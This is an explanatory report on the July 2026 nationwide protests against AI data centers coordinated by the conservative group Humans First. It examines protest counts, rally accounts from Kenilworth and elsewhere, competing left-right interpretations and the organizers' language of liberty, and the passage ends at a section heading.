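# Left and right in the July 2026 US data center protests, and the language of liberty

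## What were the July 18 protests, and who called them?

On Saturday, July 18, 2026, opponents of artificial intelligence (AI) data centers held protests across the United States. The usual count is 142 protests in 42 states. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) gives this count and describes the day as the first nationwide effort to channel anger over the building of AI infrastructure. Humans First, a conservative nonprofit that wants stricter rules on AI, coordinated the protests and called the day a "Nationwide Day of Protest". The group's chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, a right-wing movement that formed in 2009 to oppose bailouts, taxes and government overreach.

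The protests drew people from both the left and the right. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, written from a rally in Kenilworth, New Jersey, described this mixture as the possible start of a major change in American politics.

### Data centers and the objections to them

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI. The largest, known as hyperscale data centers, can use as much electricity as a city. Technology companies are building many of them to train and run AI models. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a proposal in Wake County, North Carolina, for six buildings about 70 feet tall on some 190 acres, with a capacity of 250 megawatts. At full load, they would use about as much electricity as 200,000 average American homes.

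The largest US technology companies have set aside a record $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, and the vast majority of it will go to data centers, according to Fortune (2026). More than 4,000 data centers already operate in the country, and another 3,000 are planned or under construction, according to the *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) from ACLED, a nonprofit that records protests and political violence around the world. The overview also cites a Pew Research Center estimate that 42% of Americans live within five miles of an existing or planned data center. Counts of upcoming data centers vary widely. *Data center opponents say protests signal growing political significance* (2026), from the commercial property trade outlet CoStar News, reports just over 1,500 in planning.

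Residents' complaints often begin with the power bill. A utility that takes on a very large customer may have to build new lines and generating capacity, and residents fear that it will spread the cost over every household it serves. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Residents also worry about water, which many sites use to cool their computers. One proposed project in California's Imperial County could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River. Neighbors also complain of noise, air pollution, and the loss of open land. A resident of Frederick, Maryland, told the German broadcaster DW that she accepts data centers "in the right place" but not on prime farmland. Secrecy is another common complaint. Volcovici and Baertlein (2026), in *US data center protests go national as backlash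 grows*, reported that local officials in some towns approved projects after signing nondisclosure agreements with the developers, which barred the officials from revealing the projects' details. Jander (2026), in *Datacenter Protests Center on How Facilities Are Built*, found that many opponents think projects are approved without their input.

The industry responds that its water use is less significant than that of other industries. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobbying group, told CoStar News that operators are also investing in new power generation and bringing in tax revenue that local governments need.

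### Local fights before July 2026

By the time Humans First announced its day of protest, people in hundreds of places had been fighting individual projects for months. The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracker from the AI research firm 10a Labs. According to its *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. That roughly equaled the total for all of 2025. Rogelberg, citing the same research, reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over those three months, in 49 states.

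The $130 billion includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, so it does not measure how much investment opponents have stopped for good. Opposition is also not always the only cause of a setback. Natelli Investments, the developer in Wake County, withdrew its applications after protests, petitions and crowded public meetings, but it cited a change in zoning rules, which the protests may well have influenced. Rogelberg also lists regulatory compliance and an aging electrical grid among the causes of delay. Data Center Watch sells its full project-level data, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how it classified each case. Its count of groups includes state and national advocacy organizations as well as neighbors fighting a single site.

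Separate data from ACLED supports the general direction. ACLED recorded close to 75 demonstrations against data center construction in the first four months of 2026, over 40% of them in April. That month, data center demonstrations were about as numerous as demonstrations against President Trump.

One of these fights developed in Kenilworth, a borough of two square miles. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, announced in August 2025 that it would operate on the 108-acre former headquarters of the drug maker Merck. In November it broke ground on a $1.8 billion complex, helped by a $250 million state tax credit. Steel utility pylons went up along residential streets. The New Republic reports that nobody had consulted residents, who learned only in the spring that construction was going ahead and that the plans apparently included three data centers. Local teenagers went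 door to door to explain the project to adults. More than 100 people packed a nearly five-hour council meeting on June 16. The mayor, Linda Karlovitch, defended the project as good for the town, citing the property taxes CoreWeave will pay and a closed-loop cooling system that she said would use no water. Opponents dispute the claim about water.

Angry voters in Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, unseated all four city council incumbents on the ballot after the council approved a data center. In the one act of serious violence, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilor in Indianapolis, on April 6 and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson was at home but unhurt.

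Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of the year, and proposals in 14 states for a statewide moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building data centers. Members of both parties sponsored moratorium proposals. On July 14, four days before the protests, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium. It lasts one year and, according to Jander, covers projects of more than 50 megawatts.

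Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that opposition had moved beyond the neighbors of particular projects and into American political debate generally. This is partly because developers have expanded from established markets such as Northern Virginia into rural counties, many of them Republican, where residents and officials have little experience with projects this large. Data Center Watch found that people in some places organized in response to a rumor, before any developer had filed a plan.

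### The Trump administration's support for the buildout

The conservatives who joined in July were opposing data center construction that a Republican administration wants. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which aims to speed up federal permits for data centers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists other federal backing, including support for a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers. *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (Bazilian and Owens, 2026) describes how the federal government is opening energy sites and military bases to developers, but adds that federal land removes only one of many obstacles.

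The administration has also defended data centers in public. Eight days after the protests, Tim Walsh, an assistant secretary at the Department of Energy, published an opinion article in *The Washington Times* titled *The Truth About AI Data Centers*. Walsh (2026) called AI data centers central to technological progress and said it was a common misconception that they use enormous amounts of water.

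The administration has been more accommodating on electricity bills. Energy Secretary Chris Wright warned developers in December 2025 that they were losing control of the narrative. He told energy executives that in rural America "everyone's already angry because their electricity prices have risen a lot". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported the speech, found resistance to data centers as strong in deeply Republican states as among left-wing groups such as the Democratic Socialists of America. Trump took up the issue in his 2026 State of the Union address with what he called a "ratepayer protection pledge". He said the big technology companies must provide for their own power needs, and can build their own power plants, so that nobody else's prices rise (Hitchcock, 2026, *Unpacking President Trump's Directive to Big Tech*).

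So the White House had acknowledged one of the protesters' main complaints while pushing for more construction. Other Republicans were somewhere in between. Shortly before the protests, the Washington Examiner's *What to know about upcoming national day of protest against data centers* described the party as broadly supportive of data centers but uneasy about how fast they were spreading and who controlled the technology.

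### Humans First and Amy Kremer

Humans First describes its aim as an "America First AI policy", borrowing the name of the nationalist, populist wing of the American right associated with Trump. In *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, a page on a test version of its campaign website, the group calls itself "pro-innovation" and says it does not support a national moratorium on construction. It objects that technology companies impose data centers on communities without residents' consent, through secret deals, nondisclosure agreements and shell companies. The page also lists seven risks from the AI systems that companies train in the data centers, including mass surveillance, job loss and "existential risk", the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or something close to it.

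The group's public face is Kremer, a Georgia activist and former flight attendant. Plautz (2026), in *The right rises against data centers*, writes that few people can match her conservative credentials. After the Tea Party, she joined Trump's movement early and campaigned for him with the group Women for Trump. She then helped organize the rally in support of Trump in Washington on January 6, 2021, after which a crowd attacked the US Capitol. She says she took no part in the attack. Plautz calls her the founder of Humans First, while Reuters calls her a co-founder.

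In May 2026, Kremer led conservative leaders in a letter calling for strict vetting of AI systems. In June, Humans First told the news site Axios about its day of protest. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, Kremer compared the moment with 2009, seeing in both "the disconnect between the elites and the base". She said politicians in Washington were doing the bidding of technology billionaires and ignoring conservative voters, and that nothing angered those voters more than data centers. She called for protest against both the data centers and the "dangerous AI systems being built within them".

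Humans First told Axios that anyone was welcome but that its main concern was to rally conservatives, and its stated purpose was to give "grassroots conservatives" a voice. It did not present the day as a joint effort by right and left; the suggestion that liberals and conservatives might find common cause came from Axios. By July 18 Kremer's emphasis had shifted somewhat. She still compared the campaign with the early Tea Party, but she told Reuters that anger over data centers was nonpartisan and predicted that it would be a defining issue in the November midterm elections and the 2028 presidential race. She also accused Republicans of giving the technology companies a "free pass".

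### How many protests there were

The number of planned events grew about tenfold in the month after the announcement. The table lists the figures by the date each applies to.

| Date | Events | States | Events in Texas | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 18 | at least 13 planned | 5 | not given | Axios |
| July 15 | not given | 37 | at least 18 planned | Plautz |
| Before the day, reported afterwards | 120 "construction projects" | 37 | 18 | The New Republic |
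| Late July 17 to the morning of July 18 | at least 125 planned | not given | 16 planned | Volcovici and Baertlein |
| After the protests | 142 held | 42 | 18 held | Reuters |

The New Republic gives a different kind of figure, saying that the day of protest targeted 120 construction projects across 37 states, 18 of them in Texas. Plautz had given the same two numbers, 37 states and 18 in Texas, for protests, so the 120 was very likely a count of planned rallies that was mistakenly reported as a count of building sites. The New Republic article later mentions 142 protests in 42 states, which fits a growing list of rallies much better than a growing list of projects. A rally also did not need a project nearby. People at the Atlanta rally had traveled from smaller Georgia towns where developers are building the largest data centers, and the organizer in Tyler, Texas, told Reuters that she was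 alarmed by unregulated AI and its rapid growth. The 120 is therefore not good evidence of how many data centers were being challenged.

Axios attributed the first figure, 13 locations in Georgia, California, Texas, Florida and Virginia, to Humans First. Reuters named no source for its figures of 125 and 142, and did not describe checking the events individually. Both figures most likely came from the organizers' own list, since Humans First coordinated the day and its spokesman, Chris Barron, was dealing with the press. The list was apparently still changing in the final days, since the Texas figure went from 18 to 16 and back to 18.

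Later reports add little. CoStar News reported "at least 142 locations" two days later, but it took its quotation from Kremer from Reuters and may have taken the number from there too. Journalists saw some of the protests themselves, including those in Kenilworth, in Fredericksburg, Virginia, and in New Port Richey, Florida, and local organizers described others to Reuters. Protests certainly took place in many parts of the country that day. The exact total is less certain, because a list of scheduled events can include some that never happened and miss others that local groups held without registering.

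Texas had the most events, with 18, followed by Georgia with 11, California with eight, and Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana with seven each. Those six states account for 58 of the 142 events. The events reached 42 states, but the other 36 averaged only a little more than two each. Texas, Florida and Indiana lean Republican, Georgia and Pennsylvania are swing states, and Democrats dominate California. The ranking may reflect the size of the states and where developers are building as much as politics.

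No national attendance figure exists. Barron told Reuters on the day that no national or city counts were immediately available. CoStar News reported "thousands of protesters" without giving a source. The few crowds Reuters described were small, from about a dozen people in Atlanta and in Tyler to around 50 in Imperial County. If each of the 142 events drew a crowd in that range, the national total would be between about 1,700 and 7,100. Three rallies are far too few for a reliable estimate, and one big crowd elsewhere could change the total. Still, "thousands" is plausible, while nobody has produced evidence of tens of thousands.

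The July 18 figures could in principle be checked independently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a joint project of the Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, collects reports of US protests from news media, activists' social media accounts and organizers' calendars. It also takes submissions from the public, but adds those events only after confirming that they took place. Its dashboard, *US Protest Events*, lets users filter the record by date and issue. Nobody is known to have published a tally of the July 18 protests from this data or from ACLED's. Such a tally would be a better check on the number of events than on the number of people. The consortium has a crowd size for only about 30% of the protests it records, and is far more likely to have one for a large gathering than for a small rally, of which there were many on July 18.

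July 18 was still a large day of protest by the standards of this cause. ACLED had found close to 75 data center demonstrations in four months, and July 18 alone would have exceeded that number even if four in ten of the 142 events never took place. The true gap is probably narrower than these figures suggest, because ACLED may have missed small gatherings that an organizer's list would include.

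## What did reporters see at the rallies, and what did they conclude?

Only a handful of the 142 rallies have detailed published accounts. The Kenilworth rally has the most. It drew about 40 people in the rain, and writers from at least five news outlets attended. Virginia Heffernan, writing in The New Republic on July 23, described the protests as a potential "sea change" in American politics. Kat Tenbarge covered the same rally for her independent newsletter, Spitfire News. *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, a profile of Kremer published in August by the AI newsletter Transformer, gives a third account. The three accounts agree on most of what happened but differ in their conclusions. Reports from other towns are much less detailed, and few describe the crowd's politics.

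### The Kenilworth rally

The campaign against CoreWeave's data center began before the national day of protest. On May 6, dozens of people from across Union County chanted outside Kenilworth's borough hall before a meeting, as Queally (2026) reported in *Union County Residents Protest Proposed AI Data Center in Kenilworth*. A week later, residents brought cowbells and whistles to another meeting, according to Yates (2026) in *Community rallies against construction of giant data center in small NJ town*.

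A local group, the Union County Residents Alliance Coalition, led the July 18 rally. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize it, told Transformer that she hesitated when she first saw an advertisement for the national protest on Facebook, but decided when she saw it again that Kenilworth needed the attention. She knew little about the national group, and learned only on the day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. Some progressives considering coming had emailed Spaziani that they feared Humans First also stood for white nationalism, war and attacks on women's rights. Spaziani, who says she sides with neither the left nor the right, dismissed the warning.

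Transformer concluded that, for the protesters, Humans First was "a vehicle for their activism, not the cause". The dates and the interviews support this. People were protesting in Kenilworth weeks before Humans First announced its day of protest. The protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and one protester Heffernan interviewed did not recognize even the name. Transformer discloses a possible conflict of interest, since its main funder has also given money to the nonprofit that helped set up Humans First. But its account of the rally matches what the other two reporters heard.

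Smoke from Canadian wildfires had pushed the air quality index to around 170, which the Environmental Protection Agency classes as unhealthy, and a flood watch was in effect. Transformer put the crowd at more than 30 and Spitfire News at more than 40, while Heffernan wrote of "dozens". The protesters lined the main road with signs such as "Water plants, not servers", and passing cars, trucks and city buses honked in support. At 1 p.m. they prepared to march toward the CoreWeave site as heavy rain began to flood the roads. Speaking through a megaphone, Spaziani pointed to a woman named Toni, who had come in a wheelchair with an oxygen tank, and said that if Toni could be there, everyone else could keep going. Toni lives next to the construction site, and Spaziani told Tenbarge that fumes from it had put Toni in the hospital for several days, though Tenbarge reports no medical evidence for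 this.

Most complaints were about this one project and how the council had approved it. Alyssa Magnifico, 22, told Tenbarge that she found out about the data center when noisy construction began about 200 feet from her house. Wanda España expected higher water and electricity bills with little in return, and was sure that residents would have rejected the project in a vote. Magnifico does not use generative AI at all, while España uses Microsoft's Copilot at work. Tenbarge found the protesters united in wanting to recall the council members who had voted for the data center, and also angry with the mayor, Karlovitch. She wrote that local independent reporters had recently discovered that CoreWeave had written the mayor's talking points about the project.

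Karlovitch's side had blamed "outside instigators" for the protests. Jennifer Wilkes, an activist at the rally, said the mayor had agreed with a claim that the protesters were agitators from China. None of the protesters whose hometowns the reporters gave lives in Kenilworth. Magnifico and España live in Union, a much larger town next door, Wilkes lives in Roselle Park, and another protester, Tony Faber, came from Scotch Plains, about five miles away. But the site is on the border with Union, and Tenbarge points out that the data center is closer to many of the group's members than to the council. These neighbors will hear the construction and breathe its dust, but they can't vote in Kenilworth's elections, so they would need Kenilworth residents to carry out the recall they want.

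The New Republic's account of left and right focuses on Wilkes and Faber. Wilkes told Heffernan that she supported Trump and, in many or most circumstances, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Faber, who runs a small anti-Trump protest on a nearby highway, wore a "Free Palestine" shirt. Others in the crowd wore shirts with Christian slogans. Wilkes said the best thing about CoreWeave was that it had "brought our political parties together", and Faber said people across the political spectrum opposed data centers. As the rally broke up, Wilkes admitted she was worried about "hardcore Muslims taking over New York City". Then she reached out to Faber, looked at his shirt and said she agreed with it.

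A New York Post writer at the same rally remarked that the crowd looked like "mostly lefties". She was wearing a jacket from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Heffernan disagreed with her, but both were judging strangers by their appearance. The interviews are better evidence, and they are consistent with both impressions. Magnifico said she and the friends standing with her lean left. Faber is also on the left, Spaziani identifies with neither side, and Wilkes is the only named protester on the right. Transformer says its interviewees included Republicans but doesn't say how many. A left-leaning majority with a Republican minority would fit every account. This mix would be unsurprising, since Tenbarge describes Kenilworth as a Republican pocket in a Democratic state, and many of the protesters came from outside Kenilworth.

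Heffernan's account exaggerates in places. She writes that "the whole town of Kenilworth" seemed to understand what CoreWeave had done. The borough has just under 8,500 residents, and about 100 people attended the long council meeting in June, some of whom probably lived elsewhere. She also calls the 400,000-square-foot complex "a massive bite" out of a borough of two square miles. That floor area equals about nine acres, less than 1% of the borough's land, although CoreWeave's whole 108-acre site makes up about 8%. And she writes that the company had "seized" residents' land, although she reported earlier in the article that CoreWeave had largely bought it. These exaggerations suggest caution about her broader statements, but they don't cast doubt on her interviews.

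### Turnout and politics at other rallies

Reports from five other places give the size of the crowd. Gaby Del Valle attended the rally in Spring Hill, Florida, for The Verge's *The right-wing boomers protesting data centers have a lot in common*, and also discussed it in an interview, The Verge's *The left and right agree on one thing*. Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, supports data centers. He attended the rally in Charles Town, West Virginia, and described it in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*. The other three figures come from Reuters, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center protest held at Georgia Capitol as part of nationwide demonstration* (2026) gave the same figure for Atlanta.

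| Rally | Reported size | Source of the figure | Reported politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | about 50 | a rally leader, speaking to Reuters | the leader leans left; nothing on the rest |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | more than 30 or more than 40 | Transformer; Spitfire News | Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12 to 15 at its peak | Steidler | two visible signs of Democratic sympathy |
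| Atlanta, Georgia | about a dozen | Reuters; FOX 5 Atlanta | not reported |
| Tyler, Texas | about a dozen | Reuters | the organizer calls herself a "political nomad"; nothing on the rest |
| Spring Hill, Florida | just under a dozen | The Verge | right-leaning; many Trump voters |

The six crowds totaled roughly 140 people. Reporters described the politics of the crowd itself in only three cases, and they based those descriptions on a few conversations, a chant or a T-shirt.

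The best-documented conservative rally took place on a Saturday morning outside the town library in Spring Hill, Hernando County. The protesters faced no immediate threat, because the county commission had unanimously approved a one-year moratorium on large data centers in June. The local group, No Data Centers Hernando County, was collecting signatures for a permanent ban. Del Valle told The Verge's interviewer that the people she spoke to were proud Trump voters. They worried about their groundwater, about industrial chemicals known as PFAS getting into it, and about new development where housing costs had already soared. One woman, who worked in information technology, had found Humans First on Facebook and saw the irony in that. She accepted that some data centers are necessary but objected to a very large one nearby.

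Some of what people told Del Valle was false or badly exaggerated. One person said all cattle born near data centers were stillborn. Del Valle traced the story to one Texas farmer who claimed to have had one stillborn calf. She also thought many people had an outdated idea of how much water data centers use. But she did not consider the protesters ignorant, and said they understood that the online services they use need buildings somewhere.

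In Charles Town, Steidler found two activists when the rally began at 10:30 a.m. and between 12 and 15 by the time he left, shortly after 11. Nearly all were senior citizens, and they mostly held their signs in silence. One briefly chanted "No GOP data centers", and another wore a shirt for a Democratic candidate for the state legislature. A man watching from across the street guessed that the protesters had grown tired of No Kings, the series of mass protests against Trump. Steidler's politics may have affected what he chose to report, but he gives specific times and numbers and describes the protesters as respectful. He could have missed people who came after he left. He also noted that neighboring Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the highest concentration of data centers in the country, had no rally, so the day's volunteers did not simply come from the places with the most construction.

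The Imperial County figure came from Ivan DelSol, 54, who helped lead the rally there in temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit. As a leader, he had a reason to overestimate, and no second estimate is available. DelSol leans left, but a protester at the rally in El Centro, the county seat, called data centers "definitely a nonpartisan issue", according to Dodd (2026), in *El Centro joins nationwide protests against data centers*. Eva Cardona, 31, who organized the Tyler rally, had never been an activist before. She told Reuters she wanted to do something more hands-on than a Facebook post.

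Debra Davis drove from Coweta County to the rally at the state capitol in Atlanta. A developer may build directly behind her home, and she told FOX 5 Atlanta that the project could ruin the wetlands and old forest there and force her neighbors to move. The station cited Georgia Tech research that found counties with data centers gain jobs and income, but metropolitan areas benefit more than rural towns. The same researchers found that local electricity prices rise by about 5% after a data center opens. If they are right, people from small towns, like those who came to Atlanta, have more reason than city residents to expect a bad deal.

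Local organizers told Reuters that attendance had fallen short of their expectations in some rural areas and in big cities such as Atlanta. Barron, the Humans First spokesman, said the group was "thrilled with the turnout". The Polish Press Agency, in a report that ran in the Polish daily Nasz Dziennik as *USA* (2026), attributed the figure of 142 directly to the organizers. It also reviewed material posted online and judged most of the rallies to be small, with a few dozen people each. That is more than the dozen or so that reporters found in four of the six places above. The agency's impression could be too high, because people may be more likely to post footage of a large crowd than of a small one.

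### The New Republic's case for a sea change

Heffernan says that right and left protested together, that the movement was authentically local, and that the protesters had specific goals. According to the article's subheading, a day uniting the two sides "portends a potential sea change" in politics. The Kenilworth rally supports some of these claims much better than others.

**Protesting together.** The Kenilworth rally is good evidence that Trump supporters and opponents can protest together and get along. But The New Republic praises the "brotherly solidarity" of protesters at "any one of the 142 protests", and Heffernan had attended one. That rally was probably unusual, at least in how much attention it received. Tenbarge chose Kenilworth because it was the closest rally to her home in New York, and many other journalists live nearby. Steidler also picked a rally he could drive to. Choosing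 rallies for convenience doesn't favor either party, but it makes the rallies described in detail a poor guide to the protests as a whole.

Heffernan's claim also depends on how people were distributed among the rallies. If there were 100 rallies of equal size, and 50 drew only Republicans while 50 drew only Democrats, the national total would be evenly split between the parties. The total would be the same if every crowd were half Republican and half Democratic. In both cases, left and right would have protested against the same thing on the same day, but they would have come together in person only in the second.

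Kenilworth had a mixed crowd, but Spring Hill's looked conservative, and the only political signals Steidler noticed in Charles Town were Democratic. One-sided crowds would not demonstrate solidarity between left and right, but they would not prove that the two sides refuse to work together either, because a small rally draws people who live nearby, and in many places most residents vote the same way.

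Researchers could settle the matter by choosing rallies at random, asking every third or fourth person at each one how they had voted in 2024, and reporting the mix at each rally as well as the national total. No such survey of the July 18 protesters has come to light. The crowds were small enough that a reporter could have asked nearly everyone present, but no published account describes anyone doing so.

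An alliance would require the two sides to plan together and keep doing so, which a mixed crowd alone does not show. Kenilworth offers a little evidence of such cooperation. Wilkes said she belonged to about six volunteer groups around New Jersey, and local activists of different views had been attending the same council meetings since the spring. The national evidence points the other way. Transformer reports that Humans First, which called the day of protest, began with separate left and right coalitions inside one organization and became a purely conservative group in April. Kremer explained that people in a movement have to trust those they work with, and that her supporters and the left's would disagree about Trump.

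To establish that the rallies were authentically local across the whole day, we would need to know when each local group formed, who organized its rally and who paid for it. In Kenilworth, the answers to the first two questions clearly point to a local origin. Faber called the New Jersey groups "as authentic as it gets", and the protests there in May, before Humans First had announced anything, support him. The group in Hernando County had its own local demand and petition, and Imperial County had a specific project to oppose.

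Tyler and Atlanta fit the description less well. Cardona was worried about AI in general, and she organized her first protest on a date that a national group had chosen. FOX 5 Atlanta identified the volunteer who spoke to reporters there as a Humans First activist, although Davis and others had come because of projects near their homes. So people often had local grievances even when the event wasn't local. Critics have gone further and called the whole campaign astroturf, meaning that it poses as local while a hidden sponsor runs it. Wilkes called that charge "asinine". She could speak with authority about her own groups, but no single protester could know how all 142 events came about.

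Heffernan found the protesters' focus "especially striking" and argued that it would protect them from infighting. In Kenilworth, the protesters did have clear goals. They wanted to stop the CoreWeave project and remove the council members who had approved it. Faber hoped more broadly that the fight would help break New Jersey's machine politics and its system of corporate tax breaks. This hope follows from the project's state tax credit.

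The goals were specific, however, and they differed across the country. People in Spring Hill wanted a permanent ban and thought that a moratorium did too little. Reuters reported that organizers from the groups involved were asking for openness about new projects, protection for natural resources and health, well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises. These are conditions for building data centers, since the union jobs depend on the centers being built. Kremer, who chairs the group that called the Spring Hill protest, and some other organizers also said they did not support moratoriums such as New York's.

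This disagreement weakens Heffernan's argument about infighting. A local group trying to stop one project has little to argue about, but groups trying to agree on a state or federal law have to settle whether they want a ban, a pause or stricter conditions. The best evidence of shared goals would be a written list of demands signed by groups on both sides, but none of the reports from the rallies mentions one. Humans First had its own policy positions, but local groups could join the day of protest without adopting them, and many of the people in Kenilworth did not know what those positions were.

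Almost nothing a reporter could see on July 18 would establish a sea change. The evidence would come later, if people voted for candidates they would once have rejected, parties changed their policies, or left and right groups kept working together after their local fight ended. The New Republic's wording is also very cautious. The article says only that the protest "portends a potential" change, and it sets no date by which the change should be visible. Heffernan does compare the protests with the Tea Party and with Occupy Wall Street, the left-wing protest movement of 2011, but has only one day's events to go on.

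A woman in Florida gave the nearest thing to direct evidence. She told Del Valle that she was against everything Democratic, but would vote for a Democrat or an independent if Byron Donalds won the Republican primary for governor. Trump had endorsed Donalds, who had received a lot of money from the AI industry and from groups that develop data centers. She was one voter, angry enough about data centers to discuss them with a reporter, and she was stating an intention weeks before the primary. Her answer shows that the issue can outweigh party loyalty for some people, but not for how many.

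### Other readings from July

Reuters called opposition to data centers one of "the few issues uniting Americans across ideological lines", citing a June poll in which only a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction. This claim is about shared opinion, so it is more modest than Heffernan's claim about people acting together. The national figure alone cannot show that the two parties agree, since that depends on how each party's supporters answered.

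*The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026), published by the culture and technology site *Boing Boing*, came closer to Heffernan's view. It pointed out that Humans First's complaints about water, electricity, noise, surveillance and weak local control closely resembled those of progressive groups. The article relies on a long quotation from The Verge's report on Spring Hill, so the two are not independent accounts. In the quoted passage, The Verge says the backlash "may cement new, surprising political alliances", based on a poll and on the similarity between conservative and liberal concerns. It also mentions a fear of Chinese infiltration that is more common on the right. Similar complaints make cooperation easier but don't show that it is happening, and a rally of fewer than a dozen conservatives is little evidence of it.

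Del Valle offered a different view in her interview with The Verge. She sees the conflict as one between populists, who distrust powerful elites, and technocrats, who want experts to manage the new technology well. At a conference she had attended the previous year, people from the center-left and the center-right nearly all favored AI and nuclear power. Populists in both parties were skeptical. If she is right, each party has split, and the division between left and right has become less important on this subject. That would explain why voters in Spring Hill were angry with a Trump-endorsed candidate. It would also mean that "left and right" is too broad a description of who was protesting, since large parts of each side want the data centers.

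Del Valle called it an open question whether the backlash was "strong enough to shake people's other partisan concerns". She gave the example of a voter who wants strict immigration enforcement and no data center nearby. If the Democrat opposes data centers and the Republican supports deportations, that voter has to decide which matters more. Protesters don't have to choose, so Wilkes could support ICE and still stand beside Faber in Kenilworth.

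Tenbarge, writing in Spitfire News, drew a more partisan conclusion from the same rally that Heffernan attended. She also saw a diverse crowd in which party membership did not divide people. But she had reported in March that Trump-supporting Republicans were quietly behind Humans First's efforts to rally leftists in New York, and she had begun to suspect that the movement could help conservatives who wanted a new populist identity. The turnout in the rain made her think that Humans First had an edge over politicians who merely announced moratoriums or talked about sharing the profits from data centers. She also saw Democrats and progressives rushing to establish themselves on the issue. On this reading, both parties are competing for the voters in the mixed crowd, and one party may eventually win most of them. That could change American politics a great deal without producing a lasting alliance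 between left and right.

Steidler rejected the idea that conservatives were in revolt. He argued from the chant and the T-shirt in Charles Town that there was "no evidence" that Humans First was a conservative organization. But two people at an open rally cannot reveal the politics of the group that advertised it. Kremer's career and the Trump campaign veterans on her staff are far better evidence, and they indicate that the group is conservative. Heffernan would presumably have welcomed the same two protesters as a sign of unity. Their presence suggests that a conservative group's call brought out some Democrats in West Virginia, and that Steidler found no obvious conservatives among the people standing with them.

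Steidler's other conclusion, that Humans First was "off to a slow start", is better supported. His count in Charles Town is close to those from Atlanta, Tyler and Spring Hill, and organizers admitted to some disappointment. Crowds of a dozen fall far short of what Kremer had predicted four days earlier, that the protests would power a revolt on the scale of the Tea Party. But the cause had previously consisted of separate local fights, and getting small groups to turn out in dozens of states on one day was new.

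## What did the organizers mean by "unaccountable" and "liberty"?

Reuters summed up the cause behind the July 18 rallies with two phrases from Humans First, which objected to the "unaccountable" buildout of data centers and to an "unacceptable infringement on our liberty". Both phrases come from one sentence on the group's website. Jander quoted the whole sentence, including a part Reuters left out, which described a buildout "with no say from communities and significant local impacts". The full sentence is largely a complaint about who gets to decide, but someone who read only the Reuters excerpts could think that Humans First regards any data center as an attack on freedom.

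Humans First also wrote on the website that "each community must be able to decide" whether to have a data center. That supports this reading, since a community could also say yes, and it is consistent with the group's refusal to back national or state moratoriums.

### The wrongs that Humans First named

On the test version of its website, Humans First complains about shell companies and nondisclosure agreements. A shell company lets a developer buy land or apply for permits under an unfamiliar name, and a nondisclosure agreement then stops local officials from telling residents whose project it is. The secrecy can also affect sellers. Ida Huddleston, an 82-year-old landowner in Kentucky, turned down $33 million for 650 acres. She and at least five other residents of her county refused to go further after learning they would have to sign a nondisclosure agreement to find out who the buyer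 was.

Humans First also objects that residents gave "no informed consent". The term comes from medicine, where a doctor must explain a procedure and get the patient's agreement before starting. If every resident had to agree to a data center in the same way, one refusal would overrule everybody else, so Humans First presumably means that the community should consent as a group. It does not say whether a council vote would be enough or whether residents should vote directly. This is the dispute in Kenilworth, where an elected council approved the project and the protesters think it had no right to do so without them.

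The same page also lists threats to "our children" and "our values" among the risks from AI. Tenbarge wrote in Spitfire News that the group's website was full of traditional conservative rhetoric about American heritage, child safety and parents' rights. These objections are mostly to AI systems, and local control over data centers would do little to address them. If a town in Georgia rejects a data center, its children can still use a chatbot trained in Texas. Humans First connects the systems to the buildings by saying that companies are training AI "in facilities your community didn't agree to host", but a town that did agree would face the same risks.

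Kremer made a broader argument on July 14 in an article for RealClearEnergy, an energy news and opinion site. According to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*, she repeated her comparison with the Tea Party. She wrote that the battle in 2009 was over bailouts and Obamacare, the health insurance law Congress passed in 2010, and that it was now over "runaway big tech, dangerous AI, and AI hyperscale data centers".

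Bailouts and Obamacare were acts of government, so the Tea Party could use "liberty" in its usual conservative sense, as protection from the state. But data centers belong to private companies, and most of them stand on land that somebody chose to sell. Kremer argues that the companies now control the government. She told Transformer that "Big Tech" had "bought off everybody in Washington DC", then officials in the states, and was now doing the same with county commissions. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* quotes her on technology leaders: "All they care about is power and control and money."

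Taken literally, this is an accusation of mass bribery, and Kremer offered Transformer no evidence for it. A weaker version is much easier to support. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes industry leaders putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) to shape AI policy. That spending is legal and public, but it could make politicians more attentive to the companies than to residents.

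### Three ideas of liberty

Political philosophers use "liberty" in several senses, and three of them help to explain what Humans First was claiming.

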